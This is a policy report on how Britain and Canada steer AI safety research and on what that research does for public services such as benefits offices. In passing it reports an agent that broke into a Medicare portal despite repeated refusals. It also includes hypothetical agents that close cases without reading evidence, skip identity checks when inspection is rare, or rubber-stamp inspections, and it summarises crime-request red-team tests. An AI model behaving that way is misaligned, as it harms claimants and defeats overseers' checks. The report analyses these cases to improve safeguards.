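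Applicants to the scheme had to study the systems around AI rather than the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates this with misinformation. Applicants could propose ways to help people recognise trustworthy content even when AI output is unreliable, but not ways to train a model to make fewer false statements. This focus is close to the downstream safety that McDermid and colleagues describe, and it excludes much of what CIFAR funds.

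The institute also suggested problems in particular services for researchers to study, though they could propose their own. AI assistants for police call handlers could send help to the wrong place, or fail at the same time in a crisis. Public bodies lacked both figures on how much people relied on chatbots for legal and medical advice and a standard way to judge how much reliance was reasonable.

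Researchers submitted more than 300 applications, each proposing its own research question. Over 150 outside reviewers helped cut these to 82, which an independent expert panel assessed for merit and potential impact. The institute, a government body, then chose the final 20, fewer than 7% of applicants. Each project could receive up to £200,000, well above the value of a Canadian Catalyst Grant.

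At least five of the 20 projects in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* have a clear connection to public services or the bodies that oversee safety:

| Lead organisations | Subject |
|---|---|
| University of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University | Safety of AI systems in the public sector, including the staff who use them |
| Newton's Tree, a health technology company | Introducing and overseeing language models in clinical care |
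| Ulster University | Agents in judicial decision-making |
| Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square | AI in high-hazard workplaces |
| University of Nottingham | Investigating AI incidents and learning from them |

The Nottingham project addresses a gap that the Medicare breach exposed. Another of the scheme's themes includes the risks of using AI for decisions in local government, but even there no project title mentions benefits, tax or immigration.

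The institute expected the projects to produce important findings within 12 months of the announcement. Its awards page lists titles and researchers but no findings, so it offers no evidence yet that a hospital or council has changed its practices. That is a weakness in a scheme meant to lead to practical safeguards. The British design suits public services better than CIFAR's, but its well-chosen topics may still not produce useful results.

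### The British institute's own research

The grants are a small part of the UK AI Security Institute's work. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced AI makes them worse. Its subjects include cyberattacks, crime, dangerous science, systems that act without human control, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society.

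The institute's work on crime shows how a department can take part from the beginning. The institute worked with the Home Office and police to map how criminals might use AI. It and its government partners then wrote requests for technical help with crimes. Some were openly criminal, such as asking how to hide embezzlement from auditors, while others could also have an innocent purpose. Researchers reworded the requests to create a large set and gave them to several models. Another language model graded each reply as a refusal, a reply with little substance or substantial help.

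A high share of substantial replies suggests that the developer hasn't trained the model well enough to refuse. The institute acknowledges that the tests used only text and a single question at a time, while a real criminal could keep asking. It also acknowledges that they measured whether the model complied, not whether its advice would work.

The institute passes the results to AI companies, which can improve their models before release. It also briefs officials in Britain and abroad, and turns its findings into shared standards. The Home Office can therefore benefit without installing anything, but only when the fault is in the model itself.

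### Help from other countries

Canada, Britain, the United States, Singapore and Australia belong to an international network of safety institutes. The American member is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singapore and Britain lead the language tests that Canada contributed to. Canada and Australia jointly lead the network's work on AI-generated content and have signed a separate agreement to cooperate on AI safety.

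So far, this cooperation has probably helped departments most by producing methods, such as Singapore's advice on testing a whole system and the Australian guidance on automated tests. A Canadian benefits office can use these methods without sending anyone's medical records abroad. Test results from other countries are harder for it to apply because its rules, forms and claimants are different.

### From a research result to a benefits office

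Departments do not have to follow the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice. The institute's first blog post, for example, gives guidance on how to report AI evaluations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could require every department to follow that guidance by adding it to the directive on automated decisions.

A new method also takes a lot of work to apply. If Jiang finds a reliable way to estimate rare failures, someone, perhaps the NRC's lab, would have to turn it into software and instructions that a department can use. The benefits office would then need medical experts to decide what counts as a serious omission, and permission to use old claims for the test. A one-year research grant is unlikely to pay for any of this, and an office without its own testing budget would probably not use the method.

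The courts network has a better chance than most of getting its tool to the people who need it, because judicial officers are involved in the design and the researchers intend to develop, validate and deploy the tool themselves. But the funding lasts only two years, until late 2027, and forgery software will keep improving after that. Courts that adopt the tool will need someone to keep updating it, and CIFAR has not said in its published plans who that will be.

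## What happens to safety research when government priorities steer it

In June 2026 Mitch Davies, president of the National Research Council, told MPs that the council was dropping some strong research because it was too small or did not fit its plan well enough. He said the aim was to "focus, unambiguously, on the country's priorities". The council expects to cut about 510 jobs by 2028-29, according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2026).

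Davies was talking about the whole council, not specifically its work on AI safety. But his answer shows how steering research towards government priorities risks ending good work because nobody in government asked for it. Steering also has advantages, especially for research on public services.

### What a government can offer researchers

Governments can let researchers test systems that outsiders, including universities, cannot access without permission. In two British pilots, officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own computer systems. The pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Cabinet Office does not say how serious the weaknesses were, so the number alone is a poor guide to the benefit.

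A government laboratory may also find it easier to work with confidential files. Davies told the committee that the National Research Council runs its own AI tools in an environment secure enough for Protected B information, a federal category that includes sensitive personal data. The council built that environment for its own staff, but a similar one could hold a benefits office's old disability claims.

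Research steered by government priorities can start with a question that someone already needs answered. Davies said the council's researchers take part in industry's discussions and so know what firms need. If they did the same with the benefits office, its caseworkers could define what counts as a serious omission before the study began, and the office would have a reason to use the finished test.

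Governments will also deploy many of these systems whatever researchers do. If a benefits office is going to introduce AI summaries in the spring, a study of how those summaries fail is worth funding, even if the researchers would rather work on something more original.

These advantages have to outweigh the cost of ignoring other systems. A rough way to compare two studies is:

errors prevented = errors the system makes × share the study could prevent × chance that someone uses the result

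Suppose a study could prevent half the serious errors in either of two systems. The first, which a minister favours, makes 2,000 a year, and its department has an 80% chance of using the result, so the study would prevent 800 errors a year on average. The second, a fraud score that no minister talks about, makes 20,000 a year, so the study would prevent 1,000 on average even though its department has only a 10% chance of using the result. If the government also persuaded the second department to cooperate, the fraud score would be a much better subject to study.

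### Research that takes deployment for granted

Researchers who start from a planned system may never ask whether the plan is a good one. With its grants for safer systems, the AI Security Institute wanted to prepare for much wider use of AI within two to five years and to boost public confidence. Officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada likewise describe safety research in their ministerial briefing as a way to build the trust that adoption requires. An applicant who suspected that a service shouldn't use AI at all would have to fit that argument into a programme meant to help adoption go well.

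Steered research can still be useful to a sceptic. An error rate can be a reason to improve a system or to stop it, and Amsterdam ended its fraud model project because of its test results. But steered research can lead to a system being stopped only if it compares the system with something other than a slightly better version of itself. For example, a study comparing two AI summarisers can't show that a benefits office should have hired more caseworkers instead.

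Canada's investigator-led grants leave more room for such questions. According to CIFAR, one project by Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia and her partners will develop a way for Indigenous communities to oversee how AI is introduced. A community with real power over that process could presumably refuse a system.

CIFAR's independence has limits, though. *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the CIFAR call for proposals that led to this project, describes CIFAR's programme as "independently leading" Canadian research but also as a core part of the government's institute. The programme also plans to choose questions relevant to industry, according to Research Money.

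### Who hears about a bad result?

*Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) predicted that some of the National Research Council's projects would probably be classified. Secrecy makes sense for some cybersecurity work, but a department could also use it to avoid discussing a fault in an ordinary service.

CIFAR's directors promised that their programme's work would generally be public and open source. The National Research Council could come close to that openness by publishing each project's title, method and main result, in line with the Canadian AI Safety Institute's own advice to evaluators.

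Government researchers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But private companies build most of those systems, and the institute might find it harder to be as blunt about a tool its own minister had promised to voters.

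In its national strategy, the Government of Canada takes on promoting, buying and testing AI, and adds a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products. Suppose a Canadian company sells the benefits office its summariser, wins the government's certificate and features in ministers' speeches. If the institute then finds a serious fault, the discovery will embarrass the department that houses the institute. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has hidden a result.

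Researchers outside government can have similar conflicts. Members of Amii, an institute in Edmonton, advise CIFAR's programme and win its grants. Amii is also where Ross Mitchell created Jenkins, an open-source AI scribe that hundreds of emergency doctors use in Alberta. The government says the scribe has let doctors see up to 20% more patients per shift, and there are plans to offer it across the country. If CIFAR funds a study of what Jenkins leaves out of its notes, it should choose advisers with no connection to Amii.

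Auditors have less to lose, as those in New York and Ontario showed, but developing new ways to test a system is not their job.

Governments could also separate safety research from deployment. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that the AI Security Institute should not lead the deployment of AI in public services, mainly because this would overstretch its technical staff. They suggest that the institute instead help set requirements for private testing firms, and that the national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. The institute would then have no stake in whether a department's project succeeded, though the testing firms might if they depended on that department for their next contract.

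### Which failures have research aimed at them?

The table compares well-known failures with 44 research projects: the 24 that CIFAR has funded for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the 20 British grants for safer systems. A project counts if its title or published description covers the failure or a direct way to prevent it, and it can count in more than one row. The British counts are rougher because the British institute published only titles and broad themes. The table leaves out the National Research Council's 13 projects, which have no public descriptions.

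| Failure | Canada | Britain | What the projects study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong debts and fraud flags (Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Wrong decisions that people struggled to challenge (Australia, Michigan) | 0 | 0 | – |
| A purchase that gave accuracy little weight (Ontario) | 1 | 0 | Certifying AI for particular jobs |
| A chatbot that got local rules wrong (New York) | 0 | 0 | – |
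| Worse answers to unusual phrasing (New York) | 1 | 0 | Bias against Nigerian Pidgin |
| Faulty AI notes and summaries (Ontario, the Home Office) | 0 | 1 | Language models in clinics |
| Staff who accepted wrong suggestions (the Los Angeles experiment) | 2 | 1 | AI-written code, sympathetic chatbots, clinical oversight |
| An agent that went beyond its limits (Australia) | 3 | 2 | Guardrails, formal rules, groups of agents |
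| An incident reported too late (Australia) | 0 | 1 | Investigating AI incidents |

Only 11 of the 44 projects appear in the table. Five of them are about agents, which have so far done little documented harm in public services. None is about benefit scoring or appeals, despite the scale of Robodebt. By comparison, at least seven of the 44 deal with misinformation or political persuasion. A British project led from Cambridge is about AI safety in the public sector generally and may cover some of the empty rows, but its title is too broad to place it in any of them.

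Researchers do study the problem, even where the count is zero. Universities have worked on biased scoring for years. In 2024, CIFAR itself funded a project outside the safety programme on errors in decision-making algorithms and on how people with an unfavourable label could do better in the long term.

Some of these failures could be found or fixed without research. Anyone who compared a few payslips with the government's estimates could have shown that Robodebt's averaging was wrong. Supply Ontario could give accuracy more points when it scores bids for its next purchase.

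There is much more to learn about appeals. The benefits office doesn't know what share of its wrong refusals are appealed, or whether a clearer letter would lead more people to challenge them. A researcher could randomly assign people one of two versions of the letter and have experts review a sample of the refusals, but only with the office's cooperation. Researchers who choose their own topics have little chance of doing such a study, but steering makes it possible.

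Researchers' freedom to choose their topics hasn't filled the gap so far. Davidson lists algorithmic bias and discrimination among the problems that CIFAR's programme is meant to address, so a study of fraud scores would fit. The published awards don't show whether anyone proposed one. Researchers may well have avoided the subject because departments control the data.

There is a reasonable case for a national institute to leave such work to others. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs want the Canadian institute to concentrate on the most severe global risks, which countries can only address together. A department can fix its own benefits system without international agreement. But this division of labour protects claimants only if somebody also funds research on the department's systems.

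### From safety to adoption and security

The political mood changed in early 2025. Canada's proposed AI law, which covered "high-impact" systems, died in January when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. With the new name, the institute focused more on security risks, including threats to national security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

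British research on public services continued after the change, since the institute announced its 20 grants for safer systems under the new name. techUK reports that the institute concentrates on research that academia and industry can't do or aren't doing. A study that needs a department's confidential case files would meet that test, but errors in benefit decisions aren't among the institute's priority risks.

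In February 2025, Nicolas Papernot, a director of CIFAR's programme, called safety "a prerequisite to being able to adopt AI", and his co-director, Catherine Régis, said people would not adopt AI that they considered unsafe. By June, governments had moved further towards adoption, and Régis said the shift worried her, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. She thought Canada could still use its research strength as a form of soft power.

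Defending safety research as a way to increase AI adoption was probably good politics in 2025. It also makes research on the fears of people who can choose whether to use AI easier to justify than research on the problems of benefit claimants, who have no such choice.

Ministers began talking about safety again after the agent incidents of mid-2026. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called AI safety a key government priority. He and his G7 counterparts discussed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In October the British government said that, as part of its cybersecurity rules, it would look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

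Other governments' priorities can steer research too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a report that the White House asked AI companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it can't be sure of testing the next one British departments use.

On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, The Straits Times reported. The same ministry runs the model that refers older claimants for checks much more often than younger ones, and less accurately. Both problems can hurt the same people, but since the summer ministers have spoken mostly about attackers and powerful new models.

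### How much does alignment research help a public service?

Canada and Britain jointly fund research on alignment (keeping AI to its intended goals) through the Alignment Project. In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million to the fund, then worth C$29 million. By March 2026 the fund had awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI had committed about £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also backed the fund. Their money pays for far more work than Canada could afford alone, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to criticise a sponsor's model.

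This research would have made little difference to most of the failures in the table. A perfectly obedient AI system would have sent the Robodebt letters, because the instructions themselves were wrong. A chatbot with good intentions would still lack information about a New York law that is missing from its sources.

Alignment matters more once a department uses agents. An agent chooses many of its own steps, so officials can't write a rule for each one. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal carried on after repeated refusals. A department can restrict what its own agents open, but it usually can't retrain a vendor's model to stop when refused.

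Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is working on a closely related problem with funding from the Alignment Project. According to Brooks, he wants to know whether extra training can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave in use, or whether the model needs more basic safeguards. Suppose the benefits office rewards an agent for closing cases, and the agent learns to close them without reading the medical letters. Staff notice this in 40 cases, and the vendor retrains the agent on those. The office then has to decide whether the agent has stopped doing this in all cases or only in those that look like the 40. If it can't tell, it should take away the agent's power to close cases.

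Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is looking for guarantees that hold when several agents work together. She plans to use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. In a simple invented case, a benefits agent earns one point for each case it closes. By skipping an identity check, it saves enough time to close one more. If a second agent inspects the case and reports the missing check, the first loses 20 points. When the second agent inspects a share *a* of cases, skipping the check pays on average only if:

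1 > 20 × *a*

The first agent therefore gains by skipping checks if the second inspects fewer than 5% of cases, and loses if it inspects more. Setting the rate at 6% may not protect an office if the second agent also earns points for speed. That agent may then do best by approving everything without looking, which would reduce the real inspection rate to zero. The office needs a guarantee that covers both agents, and a person who sometimes checks the second agent's inspections.

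Work like this will become more useful to departments as their agents take more steps between human checks and are allowed to make payments or change records. A caseworker can catch a bad letter drafted by an assistant before it goes out, but an agent that closes 500 cases overnight can make the same mistake in all of them before anyone arrives at work.
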